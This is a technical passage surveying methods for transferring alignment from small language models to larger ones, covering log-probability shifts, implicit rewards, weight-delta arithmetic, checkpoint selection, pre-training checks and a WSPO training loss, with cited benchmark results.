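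In most of their tests of vision and language models, this method was about as accurate as emulated fine-tuning. But the developer has to train the reward model for this purpose, whereas emulated fine-tuning works with any published pair. The language experiments used supervised examples of good answers, so they don't show how well the method works with human preferences or verifier rewards.

Chijiwa and colleagues prove that, if the new base model's predictions are close to the old one's and the rewards are not too uneven, the combined predictions will also be close. A much stronger base model may well differ too much for this result to offer much assurance. In one case, with Falcon 3 models of 7B and 10B, the reward lowered scores on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, below those of the untouched base models. The 1B model used in training had barely improved at programming, and the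 researchers believe its reward acted as noise.

### When training becomes cheaper

Generating a token takes arithmetic roughly proportional to the number of parameters. If a 70B model alone takes 70 units per token, adding two 7B models raises the total to 84, a 20% increase. Replacing the pair with one 7B reward model would make it 77. A search that generates 16 tokens for each one it keeps would take 16 × 84 = 1,344 units per token kept, about 19 times as much as the strong model alone. At 16 bits per parameter, the pair also adds 28 gigabytes of memory to the strong model's 140, and each model needs additional working memory for the text so far.

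Measured times differ from these estimates because they also depend on how fast the hardware loads parameters and whether the models run one after another or at the same time. The table compares the estimates and measured times with those for the strong model alone.

| Strong model and addition | Arithmetic per token | Measured time per token | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B with a 7B pair | 1.20 times | 1.52 times | Mitchell and colleagues |
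| 32B with a 1.5B pair | 1.09 times | 1.33 times | Zhang and colleagues |
| 13B with a 7B pair | 2.08 times | 1.53 times | Chijiwa and colleagues |
| 13B with a 7B reward model | 1.54 times | 1.07 times | Chijiwa and colleagues |

Mitchell and colleagues recovered the lost speed with speculative decoding. The aligned small model drafts several tokens, the other two models check them in one pass, and generation resumes from the first disagreement. This raised the speed from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second, compared with 9.3 for the 70B model generating normally. But a directly trained 70B model could also use speculative decoding, so the method doesn't remove the extra computation that the small pair requires.

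Training requires a lot of compute upfront but adds none to each answer. If the 70B model trains on its own outputs, each training token takes 70 units of compute to generate, 70 to score with the reference model, 14 to score with the small pair and about 210 for the update, or about 364 in total. Applying the shift during generation takes 14 extra units per token. Training therefore uses less compute overall once the model has generated more than about 26 tokens for users for every token it trained on.

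Fu and colleagues' runs converged within 70 steps, each with 2,048 answers of at most 16,384 tokens, for a total of at most 2.3 billion training tokens. If a 70B model needed a run of the same size, the compute saved by not applying the shift during generation would make up for the training compute after at most about 61 billion generated tokens, or roughly 6 million reasoning answers of 10,000 tokens each. Failed runs and comparisons would raise that number, possibly several times over.

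Applying the shift during generation overtakes training in total computation much sooner when the small models are nearly as large as the strong one. Running a pair of 4B models alongside an 8B model doubles the arithmetic. Fu and colleagues needed about 25 hours on eight GPUs to train an 8B model on a 4B pair's shift. If time is proportional to arithmetic, the pair's extra work during generation would exceed that training time once the 8B model's own work had taken about 25 hours on the same machine.

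Correction during generation is therefore better for trying out a pair, for behaviour few users need, or for a strong model its owner will soon replace. Training takes less compute overall for a widely used model with a settled behaviour.

### Control, access and new prompts

A developer who applies the shift during generation can change its strength, even for a single request. Liu and colleagues varied the multiplier from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA. Answers became steadily more truthful as the multiplier rose, but they were most informative at 0.4, perhaps because a stronger correction makes the model decline more questions. Mitchell and colleagues mixed the shifts of two 7B models, one trained to be helpful and the other to be harmless, and could adjust the balance without retraining. A model trained on the shift has a fixed strength, and changing it normally takes another training run.

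The method also works without access to the strong model's parameters, as long as its provider reveals enough of the next-token probabilities. Liu and colleagues could see probabilities for only GPT-3.5's five most likely tokens, so they tested it only on multiple-choice questions about recent news. Applying the shift from a 7B pair, whose second checkpoint had been trained on relevant articles, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. However, the strong model remains unaligned, and anyone who can run it without the small pair gets its original behaviour.

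When the shift is applied during generation, the small pair has to supply a correction at every token of each new response, even when the problem is too hard for it. A trained model no longer needs the pair and can apply what it learned from many earlier examples, in which some of the errors in individual shifts may have averaged out. Fu and colleagues trained an 8B model with a 4B pair's shift, and its average score on four sets of competition problems rose from 17.3% to 47.5%, so what it learned was useful beyond its training problems. Their main comparisons did not include the same pair applied during generation, so it is unclear how much of this gain was possible without training the 8B model.

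## Adding the change directly to the weights

A developer can sometimes avoid both training on the shift and correcting every answer by doing arithmetic on the model's parameters, also called weights. Subtracting a model's parameters before alignment from those after gives a weight delta, which the developer adds to another model:

new parameters = target model's parameters + s · (parameters after alignment − parameters before)

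Here s is a scale the developer chooses. Researchers also call the delta a task vector, and adding or subtracting such vectors task arithmetic. The method needs no gradient training, and the resulting model runs as fast as the target.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and alignment moves them from (1.0, −0.5) to (1.2, −0.6). The delta is (0.2, −0.1). Adding it at a scale of 1 to a related model with parameters (0.9, −0.3) gives (1.1, −0.4), and a scale of 1.5 gives (1.2, −0.45). Adding the delta to the original model at a scale of 1 reproduces the aligned model, while a scale of 1.5 gives (1.3, −0.65), which is beyond the aligned model in the same direction.

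### Chat vectors

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) used this arithmetic in *Chat Vector* to align models in languages other than English. They continued pretraining Llama-2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, then added the difference between Llama-2-chat and the original base model. GPT-4 graded the answers to 80 translated questions with scores out of 10.

| How the Chinese model was made | Score |
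|---|---|
| Continued pretraining, then fine-tuning | 6.13 |
| The same steps, starting from Llama-2-chat | 6.46 |
| Continued pretraining, then the delta | 7.03 |
| Continued pretraining, fine-tuning, then the delta | 7.37 |

Starting the Chinese training from the chat model worked less well than adding the delta at the end, probably because the training erased some of the chat model's alignment. The delta also improved safety, cutting the fine-tuned model's unsafe answers from 66.0% to 7.5% on prompts that invite insults. However, automatic judges produced all these scores, and Huang and colleagues had no model trained with RLHF in Chinese for comparison.

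They also tried two scales on Chinese-LLaMA 13B, which other developers had adapted to Chinese.

| Model | Scale | Safety prompts answered in Chinese | Score out of 10 | Unsafe answers to insult prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining only | 1 | 20.9% | 7.07 | 2.5% |
| Continued pretraining only | 0.5 | 99.9% | 4.61 | 47.5% |
| Also fine-tuned in Chinese | 1 | 48.1% | 7.86 | 2.0% |
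| Also fine-tuned in Chinese | 0.5 | 100% | 7.89 | 1.5% |

At full scale, the delta made the model answer mostly in English, the main language of Llama-2-chat. Halving the scale fixed this but removed much of the alignment, unless the model had already learned to follow instructions in Chinese. A test of safety alone would have favoured the full scale and missed the language problem. A 7B Mistral model adapted to Traditional Chinese scored 7.77 at a scale of 0.5, compared with 7.34 for the version its developers had fine-tuned.

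### Going beyond the aligned model

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, apply a model's delta to the model itself at a scale above one. Despite the title, the "strong" model is the same size as the "weak" ones and only better aligned. Their method, ExPO, computes

new parameters = aligned parameters + α · (aligned parameters − parameters before)

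so the total scale is 1 + α. The KL penalty and noisy rewards can make alignment training stop short of the best point. If the model is still improving in the direction it has been moving, a small further step should help.

The ExPO experiments covered twelve public models of 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, all trained with RLHF or DPO. For each model, α was set to whichever of the tested values, from 0.1 to 0.5, scored highest with a separate reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the win rate corrected for the judge's preference for long answers rose for all twelve models, by 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points. The largest gain was for the 70B Tulu 2 model, from 21.2% to 25.7%. The uncorrected rate of InternLM2-20B rose from 36.1% to 46.2%, but its corrected rate rose only from 24.9% to 27.2%, so much of the apparent gain probably came from longer answers.

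In a controlled experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained a 7B model with DPO on different shares of one preference dataset. ExPO improved the model trained on 20% of the data from 12.9% to 21.3%, above the 17.3% of the model trained on all the data. The model trained on 40% improved only from 14.6% to 16.6%. As α grew, the reward rose to a peak and then fell. In the 40% model, even a very small α made answers much longer without a lasting gain in reward. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this model had learned to produce longer answers whether or not they were better, and that extrapolation amplified this tendency.

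The two checkpoints also have to come from before and after preference training. Extrapolating from a base model through its instruction-tuned version made the result worse, and using two instruction-tuned models from different base models caused a collapse.

### Carrying an update to a new version

Developers normally have to repeat the alignment work for each new base model. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether a delta can replace this work in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*. They exchanged deltas between the 8B versions of Llama 3.0 and 3.1, always at a scale of 1. The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K, competition mathematics (MATH) and instructions that a program can check (IFEval).

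| Model | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 56.6 | 19.3 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base with the 3.0 delta | 79.8 | 29.9 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 86.5 | 50.3 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.0 base | 55.6 | 17.3 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.0 base with the 3.1 delta | 82.8 | 44.7 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 81.1 | 28.8 | 76.6 |

Instruction following carried over fully in both directions. On MATH, the combined models scored close to the version that supplied the delta, whichever base they used. An old delta therefore makes a new base model usable immediately, but doesn't include any improvements the developers have since made to their fine-tuning.

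A delta can also transfer skill in a language. Fine-tuning Llama 3.0 Instruct in Turkish and adding the weight change to Llama 3.1 Instruct raised the newer model's accuracy on a Turkish knowledge test from 27.7% to 43.2%. In Sinhala, where the newer model was already better than the fine-tuned older one, accuracy fell slightly, from 33.0% to 32.3%.

To find out when transfer fails, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues took five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B and fine-tuned each on the same mathematics examples. Fine-tuning raised the last checkpoint's GSM8K score from 65.5% to 75.5%. Adding the delta from a slightly earlier checkpoint, instead of fine-tuning, raised it to 77.1%, but adding the delta from a much earlier one lowered it to 19.6%. Fine-tuning this last model raised its score to 78.6%, so adding a delta that fails by itself can still produce a good starting point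 for training.

Two papers extend this kind of transfer to other variants of a model. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) transfers the effects of distillation between the instruction-following and reasoning versions of Qwen3-4B. *AR-MAP* (2026) studies transfer from ordinary language models to diffusion language models (which produce text by removing noise) that share their layer structure.

### Why a plain delta cannot change size

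Adding the delta directly requires a matching parameter in the target model for every number in the delta. Llama-2 7B has 32 layers and internal states of 4,096 numbers, while the 13B version has 40 layers and states of 5,120. Their matrices have different shapes, so a developer cannot add one to the other. Filling the missing entries with zeros makes the addition possible, but the numbers may still be added to parameters that do something else.

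This second problem can arise even between models of identical shape. For a small delta, the change in an answer's log-probability is roughly

delta₁ · g₁ + delta₂ · g₂ + …

where each g is the rate at which the answer's log-probability rises with that parameter. In the two-parameter example, suppose these rates are 2 and −3. The delta (0.2, −0.1) then raises the log-probability by 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Another model might do the same computation with the roles of the parameters swapped, so that its rates are −3 and 2. The same delta would lower the log-probability by 0.8.

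A delta normally transfers only between models with a shared ancestor, because separately pretrained networks can't be expected to use the same parameters for the same roles. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) show this in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* with two image models that have the same architecture but different pretraining data. Adding one model's fine-tuning deltas to the second lowered the second model's average accuracy on eight tasks from 62.2% to 54.2%.

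### Attempts to map a delta between sizes

Several groups have tried translating the delta before adding it. In *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026) run the same inputs through both models and record the internal states. For each layer, they find two rotations that best turn the source model's states into the target's, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. Applying both rotations to the delta gives a matrix of the right shape for the target.

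Son and colleagues choose the output-side rotation by matching the two models' gradients at a layer's outputs instead of their output states. They use gradients because a delta builds up during fine-tuning from products of the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. Both groups tested transfer to larger models mainly on image classification. The table gives average accuracy on eight tasks.

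| Target model | Method | Before | With the mapped delta | After direct fine-tuning | Share of that gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider | Rinaldi and colleagues | 58.8% | 69.5% | 90.4% | 34% |
| Wider | Son and colleagues | 57.7% | 76.5% | 92.9% | 54% |
| Wider and deeper | Rinaldi and colleagues | 73.6% | 80.2% | 94.6% | 32% |
| Wider and deeper | Son and colleagues | 70.3% | 83.2% | 94.7% | 53% |

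Padding the delta with zeros did not improve the wider model in either study. The better mapping needs examples of the task and a loss to compute gradients from.

The evidence for language models is much weaker. Both groups moved deltas from T5-3B to the smaller T5-Large, but a developer with a small aligned model needs to move them from a small model to a larger one. Both groups also trained a new classifier on top of the result, so their tests provide little evidence about text generation.

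In *Neural Incompatibility*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) also moved task-related parameters from a larger model to a smaller one, in this case from Llama-2-13B-chat to the 7B version. Every method they tried damaged the smaller model when the two parameter spaces were not aligned first. Some reduced its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 44.2% to about 23%, roughly the level of guessing. The transferred values were often far larger than the changes that ordinary fine-tuning makes. Using fewer than 100 examples to learn a mapping between the two spaces helped, but not consistently. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025) addresses the problem by matching the meaning of the models' internal states before the transfer.

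In *Cross-LoRA*, Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025) mapped a LoRA adapter, a compact form of weight delta, from the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B to the larger Llama-3.2-3B using only the two models' weights. Accuracy on a set of hard science questions rose from 68.4% to 70.7%, almost matching the 70.8% from direct training. But on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, the mapped adapter raised accuracy only from 56.6% to 56.7%, while direct training raised it to 60.9%. Across all their models and tests, the mapped adapters' average relative gain was below 1%.

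A single direction in a model's internal states seems easier to transfer between models than a whole weight delta. *VERS* (2026) maps a direction that reduces expressions of doubt from Qwen3-1.7B to other Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion parameters. The mapped direction shortened reasoning at every size tested, although its strength needed tuning for each model. This result covers only one narrow behaviour in one model family, and alignment changes much more than that.

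Mapped deltas may be more useful as a starting point for training than as a replacement for it. An image model that started with a mapped delta from Rinaldi and colleagues needed 50 training steps to reach the level that otherwise took 150. *GRAFT* (2026) likewise starts with an adapter from another model and fine-tunes it on the new task.

### What each kind of change preserves

Adding a weight delta at a scale of 1 to the model it came from reproduces the aligned model's behaviour on every input. In any other model, the delta becomes part of a different computation, so only experiments can show its effect.

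A log-probability shift describes the result of alignment without the mechanism, and it means the same thing for a model of any size that trains on it. Feng and colleagues could therefore use a pair of 1.5B models to raise Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2024 from 72.5% to 77.6%, which a plain weight delta could not have done. The derivation of the implicit reward also gives the optimum for a given strength coefficient, whereas there is no comparable result for how a model will behave when 1.5 times a weight delta is added to it.

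But the log-probability shift loses information about the internal change. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, measured how reinforcement learning had changed the internal state from which a model computes its token scores. The 512 directions with the least influence on those scores held 79.8% of the change in the state but only 30.0% of the resulting change in the scores. For all four pairs they tried, training directly on the internal states gave better mathematics results than extrapolating the shift. However, this requires the trained model to start from the same checkpoint as the aligned one, as weight arithmetic does.

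For a new version of the same model, or one with further pretraining in another language, weight arithmetic is the better first choice. Trying it at several scales takes very little compute, as long as the developer checks language, answer length and safety separately. It cannot be used when the aligned model is small and the target is large, or when the target's parameters are not available. A developer could also combine the two methods by training a strong model on a small pair's shift, then saving the strong model's own weight delta and trying it on the next release.

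## Choosing and testing the small pair

A developer can compute a log-probability shift between any two checkpoints of a small model, but that shift may be a poor reward. Before training a strong model on it, the developer has to choose which checkpoints to compare and test whether their shift ranks the strong model's answers correctly.

### What the identity assumes

The identity that turns a shift into a reward is exact only if the earlier checkpoint is the reference model in the KL penalty, the later one is the optimum for the penalized reward, and the model is flexible enough to represent that optimum. Real pairs can violate all three conditions.

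A mismatched reference is the easiest problem to avoid. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on good answers and then trains it on preferences, with the fine-tuned model as the reference. Comparing the aligned model with the base model instead gives

log( aligned / base ) = log( aligned / fine-tuned ) + log( fine-tuned / base )

The implicit reward of the preference training is log(aligned / fine-tuned). If the aligned model is compared with the base model instead, the log ratio also rewards whatever the fine-tuning changed, such as the format of answers.

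Training also tends to stop far from the optimum. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, calculated what perfect training would do. If a fraction *a* of raters prefers one answer to another, perfect training multiplies the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's by (*a* / (1 − *a*)) to the power of 1/β. With 80% agreement and a β of 0.1, that factor is about a million. A perfectly trained Tulu 2 7B would give the preferred answer the higher probability per token in about 97% of the test pairs (the median over a range of β). The real model, trained with DPO, did so in 53%.

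The shift can still be useful despite this gap, because it measures how training changes an answer's probability. If training raises the preferred answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 and lowers the rejected answer's from 0.10 to 0.08, the aligned model still ranks them wrongly, but their shifts, +0.69 and −0.22, are in the right order.

A model's limited flexibility can reverse the order of the shifts themselves. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example with three answers and a model that has one adjustable parameter. Raising the parameter makes answer 1 more likely and answer 2 less likely. Nearly all the preference data compare answers 1 and 3, so DPO raises the parameter until answer 1 beats answer 3 by the right margin. This pushes answer 2, the best one, to the bottom:

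| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Implicit reward after DPO (approximate) | +1 | −1 | 0 |

More data of the same kind would not help, since the example already assumes unlimited preference data that follows the true reward. Real models have billions of parameters, so reversals this stark are probably rare. But these models have far more possible answers than parameters, and the implicit reward still depends on which answers the dataset compares.

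Many recipes for reinforcement learning on verifier rewards leave out the KL penalty. Suppose the verifier gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to the rest. With the penalty, the optimum gives every correct answer to a prompt the same shift. Without it, any distribution over correct answers is optimal, so differences between their shifts depend on how training happened to go. For instance, the model could come to prefer short solutions even though the verifier never rewarded brevity. The theory doesn't guarantee that such a pair is suitable, so the developer has to test it.

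### Why implicit rewards often generalize worse

An explicit reward model is a language model with an added layer that converts its internal state at the end of an answer into a score. Researchers can train explicit and implicit rewards from the same starting model, on the same preference pairs and with the same loss. They usually compare the two by accuracy, the share of new pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher reward (50% for random guessing).

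Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit rewards with explicit reward models, using three models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. The two did about equally well on new examples from the training dataset. On other datasets, the explicit model won more than 90% of the comparisons, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. The explicit model also did better when the prompts stayed the same but a different model, Llama-3 8B, wrote the answers. A small pair also scores text written by a different model when it is used to train a strong one.

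The difference affected the models that Lin, Seto and colleagues trained with these rewards. They gave a 2B model two further rounds of DPO on its own answers, using either the explicit or the implicit reward to pick the better answer in each pair. Its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that an implicit reward doesn't require the model to learn to write good answers. Their result counters the proposed explanation that implicit rewards perform poorly because writing good answers can be harder than recognizing them. The shift depends on the factor by which an answer's probability grows, not on its final probability. An answer that goes from one chance in a billion to ten in a billion has a shift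 of +2.3, yet the model will almost never write it.

They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. A 1B model's implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, even though the 1B model could not generate a single correct route. A small pair may therefore be able to judge some solutions it could not have written.

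Razin and colleagues trace the weakness to individual tokens instead. Suppose the preferred answer to a question is "Yes" and the rejected one is "No". A training step adds 0.1 to the raw score of "Yes", subtracts 0.1 from that of "No", and leaves the other words' scores unchanged. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one then lowers every log-probability by about 0.04.

| Answer | Probability before the step | Log-probability shift |
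|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5 | +0.06 |
| Sure | 0.3 | −0.04 |
| No | 0.1 | −0.14 |
| Never | 0.1 | −0.04 |

"Sure" means the same as "Yes", but its reward has fallen and now equals that of "Never". Razin and colleagues prove that such ties last throughout training if answers are one token long and the model's internal states stay fixed. Under these conditions, accuracy on words absent from training stays at 50%. An explicit reward model can do better because its score depends on the internal state. If the state after "Sure" resembles the state after "Yes", a training step that raises the reward of "Yes" also raises that of "Sure".

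In longer answers, training can lower the reward of a good paraphrase. An update's effect on a new answer is a sum over all pairs of token positions, one in the new answer and one in the training answer. When the training answer is preferred and the internal states at the two positions are similar, matching tokens raise the new answer's reward. Different tokens that would both fit in the same place tend to lower it, because they compete for probability.

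To test this, Razin and colleagues trained four models of about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four preferred answers that agreed and four rejected ones that disagreed. Explicit and implicit rewards both ranked these answers perfectly, even for new prompts. When the researchers reworded the answers, the explicit reward models still ranked them perfectly, but the implicit rewards' accuracy dropped to about 2%, meaning they almost always scored the rejected answers higher.

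The larger experiments used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and two training datasets, UltraFeedback for general chat and RewardMATH for mathematics problems. Changed wording meant paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish for the chat models, and a different set of answers for the mathematics models.

| Training data | Test | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
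| Chat | New examples from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Changed wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Changed wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards trained on chat were about ten percentage points more accurate than explicit ones on mathematics and code, which Razin and colleagues leave unexplained. But wording matters a great deal for transfer, since a strong model often expresses the same content differently from a small one. It is particularly worrying that, in the mathematics experiment, accuracy fell from near-perfect on familiar answers to almost chance on answers in another style.

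All these implicit rewards came from training on fixed preference pairs. Reinforcement learning trains a small model on its own answers, which vary in wording, so the model's shift may depend less on particular tokens, but these experiments did not test that.

More recent results are similar. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models could pick, from four answers, the one that matched the style a prompt called for, such as a precise legal definition or an explanation for teenagers. It compared an explicit reward model with the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model, both from the Tulu 3 8B family. The explicit model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly and put the matching answer first in 39.3% of cases. The implicit reward scored 55.4% and 31.1%, not far above the 50% and 25% expected from guessing. Language models wrote all the prompts and answers, so the results for real users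 may differ.

Scoring unfinished answers adds another source of error. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) examines a method that trains a model's shift to predict whether a whole answer is correct, then uses the shift to score partial answers. The paper notes that this training does not directly ensure that the partial scores are right. A pair can therefore rank finished answers well and still give poor guidance at individual tokens.

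A developer who has the preference data should train a small explicit reward model and compare it with the pair. The pair is more useful when the data are unavailable, when the alignment came from reinforcement learning, or when training the strong model requires a signal at every token.

### Choosing the later checkpoint

Training the small model for longer usually makes its shift from the original model clearer. Feng and colleagues trained R1-Distill-1.5B by reinforcement learning and saved a checkpoint every 300 steps up to step 1,500. They then trained R1-Distill-7B on the shift between the original small model and each checkpoint. The shift was weaker at step 300 than at steps 900 to 1,500. With checkpoints from step 600 on, this transfer gave better results than direct reinforcement learning on the 7B model for a comparable total training time.

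A smaller strength coefficient can amplify a weak shift, but training the small model further can also improve the shift's direction, as Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*. Their method uses only the direction of the shift, not its size, to amplify the matching parts of verifier-driven updates. Later and better checkpoints of a 4B model still generally made an 8B model learn faster on two reasoning tasks. The small model did not need to be good at a task, because the verifier supplied the rest of the signal. A checkpoint that solved only 29% of a set of logic puzzles helped the 8B model reach about 88%.

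Testing several checkpoints takes little extra compute. In Feng and colleagues' setup, training the small model for 1,500 steps took about 5,100 GPU-hours, and each transfer to the 7B model took about 32, so testing all five checkpoints would have added about 3%. The last checkpoint is a reasonable default, but a developer should also test earlier ones in case the small model learned undesirable behavior late in training.

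### Choosing the earlier checkpoint: the Color Cube case

Using the model from before training as the earlier checkpoint can work badly, even though it seems the natural choice and is the one in the identity. Park and colleagues found such a case when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning on Color Cube, a puzzle about the colours on the faces of a rotated cube, and used the model from step 105 as the later checkpoint. The small model's answers had become much shorter early in the run, so the shift from step 0 to step 105 contained a strong push towards short answers.

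When they used this shift to guide Qwen3-8B-Base, the 8B model quickly shortened its answers and improved at first, but then stalled at 52.5% accuracy. Training it on the verifier reward alone worked better. They then replaced the step-0 reference with the step-30 checkpoint, by which point the small model's answers had already shortened, and the 8B model reached 89.5%.

Shifts along a training run add up, which shows what the replacement did:

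shift from 0 to 105 = shift from 0 to 30 + shift from 30 to 105

Moving the reference to step 30 removes from the implicit reward everything the small model learned in the first 30 steps, including any real progress on the task. In this case, the change clearly helped more than it hurt.

A later reference can also be justified in theory, under ideal conditions. Suppose both checkpoints are optima for the same reward r and the same original model, but the earlier one had a stronger KL penalty, β₁, than the later one, β₂. For answers to one prompt, the shift between them is

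r · ( 1/β₂ − 1/β₁ ) + a constant

This is the same reward on a smaller scale, so moving the reference would only weaken the reward. The Color Cube run did not behave this way, since its early and late changes had very different effects on the 8B model.

Binary Matrix, another reasoning task, showed the same pattern. The small model's answers shortened sharply between steps 30 and 45. The 8B model levelled off at 81.5% with a step-0 reference but reached 96.0% with a step-45 reference. Park and colleagues caution that moving the reference changes the whole shift, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of length. The experiments also used a verifier throughout. If a strong model were trained on the shift alone, nothing would counteract a push towards short answers, so the choice of reference may matter even more.

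The developer should plot the small model's average answer length and accuracy over the training run. If length changes sharply early on and accuracy keeps improving later, a checkpoint from just after the change is worth trying as the reference, as well as the original model.

### Checks before a large run

The checks need a few hundred prompts that the small model never trained on. Before its own training starts, the strong model writes several answers to each prompt at the length planned for training, and a verifier or human raters judge them. Each test item pairs a better and a worse answer to the same prompt.

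The first thing to check is the shift's accuracy on these pairs. With 400 independent pairs, chance can move the result by about five percentage points either way, so 54% would not be convincing evidence that the reward is useful. The developer should also compare the shift's accuracy with that of simpler scores, such as the aligned small model's own log-probability or a rule that always picks the shorter answer. If the shift does no better than these, there is little reason to train on it.

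Length needs a separate check even when accuracy is good. Because token shifts add up, an average of −0.002 per token gives −2 for a 1,000-token answer and −6 for a 3,000-token answer. If the better answer is the shorter one in 75% of pairs, a shift that rewarded only brevity would be 75% accurate. Splitting the pairs by whether the better answer is shorter or longer would reveal this, since accuracy would be 100% in the first group and 0% in the second. The correlation between shift and length among answers to the same prompt is a useful second measure. If it is strong, the developer can try another reference checkpoint and repeat the test.

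The experiments of Razin and colleagues suggest testing whether the shift depends on wording. The developer has another model paraphrase the answers without changing their content, then checks whether the shift still ranks them the same way. If accuracy drops sharply, the shift depends on particular phrases, and the strong model may learn those phrases instead of the intended behaviour.

The developer should also run the accuracy test on the small model's answers. If the shift ranks those well but ranks the strong model's answers much less accurately, the reward is failing to generalize to the text it will have to score. Feng and colleagues warn that the shift becomes noisy where both small checkpoints assign the text low probability, so the checkpoints' log-probabilities for the strong model's tokens can help explain the drop in accuracy.

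Large shifts on very improbable tokens can also be misleading. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a shift of +6.9, while one that rises from 0.1 to 0.9 has a shift of only +2.2. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) multiplies each shift by the average of the token's two probabilities, which gives about 0.000003 for the first token and 1.1 for the second. Sorting tokens by this product shows which changes affect what the small model writes. If the top of the list consists of greetings and stock phrases, the strong model can probably learn little else from the pair.

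Zhou and Li's results show that ranking pairs is also easier than finding the best of many answers. The developer can have the strong model write 16 answers to each prompt, pick the one with the highest shift, and compare its quality with a random answer's. Reading the answers with the most extreme shifts often reveals a loophole, such as a confident tone or an early refusal, that can't be seen in the average accuracy.

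These checks cover the strong model's answers before training, but those answers will change as it learns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that, for reward models in general, training can lead a model to styles and lengths that were rare in the preference data, where the reward has to extrapolate. Repeating the checks on answers from a short pilot run gives an early warning of this problem. If the average shift rises during the pilot but the answers do not improve according to the verifier or the raters, the developer should change the pair or the strength coefficient before starting the full run.

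## Training on a fixed set of answers

Once a small pair has passed its checks, the simplest way to train a strong model on the pair's shift is to use existing answers. The strong model then generates no text during training, which removes the slowest part of reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues designed weak-to-strong preference optimization (WSPO) this way. On-policy methods, such as Feng and colleagues', instead apply the shift to text the strong model produces during training.

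### The loss and a training run

WSPO needs a small pair, a strong model, a frozen copy of that strong model as the reference, and a set of prompts with one answer each. For an answer y with |y| tokens, let Δ_small(y) be the small pair's log-probability shift. Let Δ_strong(y) be the strong model's own shift so far, from the frozen copy to the model in training. The loss for that answer is

( [ γ · Δ_strong(y) − Δ_small(y) ] / |y| )²

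and training minimizes its average over the dataset. The loss is zero when the strong model's shift equals the small pair's shift divided by the strength coefficient γ. With γ = 1 the strong model should change as much as the small one did, and with γ = 0.5 twice as much.

Suppose a 10-token answer has a shift of +2 under the small pair, and γ is 0.5. The strong model's target shift is then +4, which would make the answer about 55 times as likely as before. At the start, Δ_strong is zero and the loss is (−2/10)², or 0.04. When Δ_strong reaches +3, the loss has fallen to 0.0025.

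Differentiating the loss gives its gradient, where q(y) is the strong model's current probability for the answer:

( 2γ / |y|² ) · [ γ · Δ_strong(y) − Δ_small(y) ] · ∇ log q(y)

Training moves the parameters against this gradient. When the bracket is negative, the strong model has not yet moved far enough, and the update makes the answer more likely. In the first step Δ_strong is zero, so whether the answer's probability goes up or down depends only on the sign of the small pair's shift. The update weakens as the strong model approaches the target and reverses if the model overshoots. This limits how far the model moves on the answers in the dataset without a separate KL penalty, but the loss does not directly control the probabilities of other answers.

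Dividing by length changes how much each answer counts. Without it, an average error of 0.01 per token would count 100 times as much in a 1,000-token answer as in a 100-token one. But the division doesn't change where the loss is zero, so it can't remove a preference for long answers that the small model learned during alignment.

A run goes as follows:

1. Compute the log-probability of every answer under both small checkpoints, and subtract to get its shift.
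2. Compute the log-probability of every answer under the strong model before training.
3. Store these numbers and unload the small models and the frozen copy.
4. For each batch, compute the answers' log-probabilities under the strong model in training, then the loss, and update the parameters.
5. Test the result, and repeat step 4 from the original strong model with another γ if the change was too weak or too strong.

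The first three steps happen once, however many values of γ the developer tries.

### Why it does not need preference pairs

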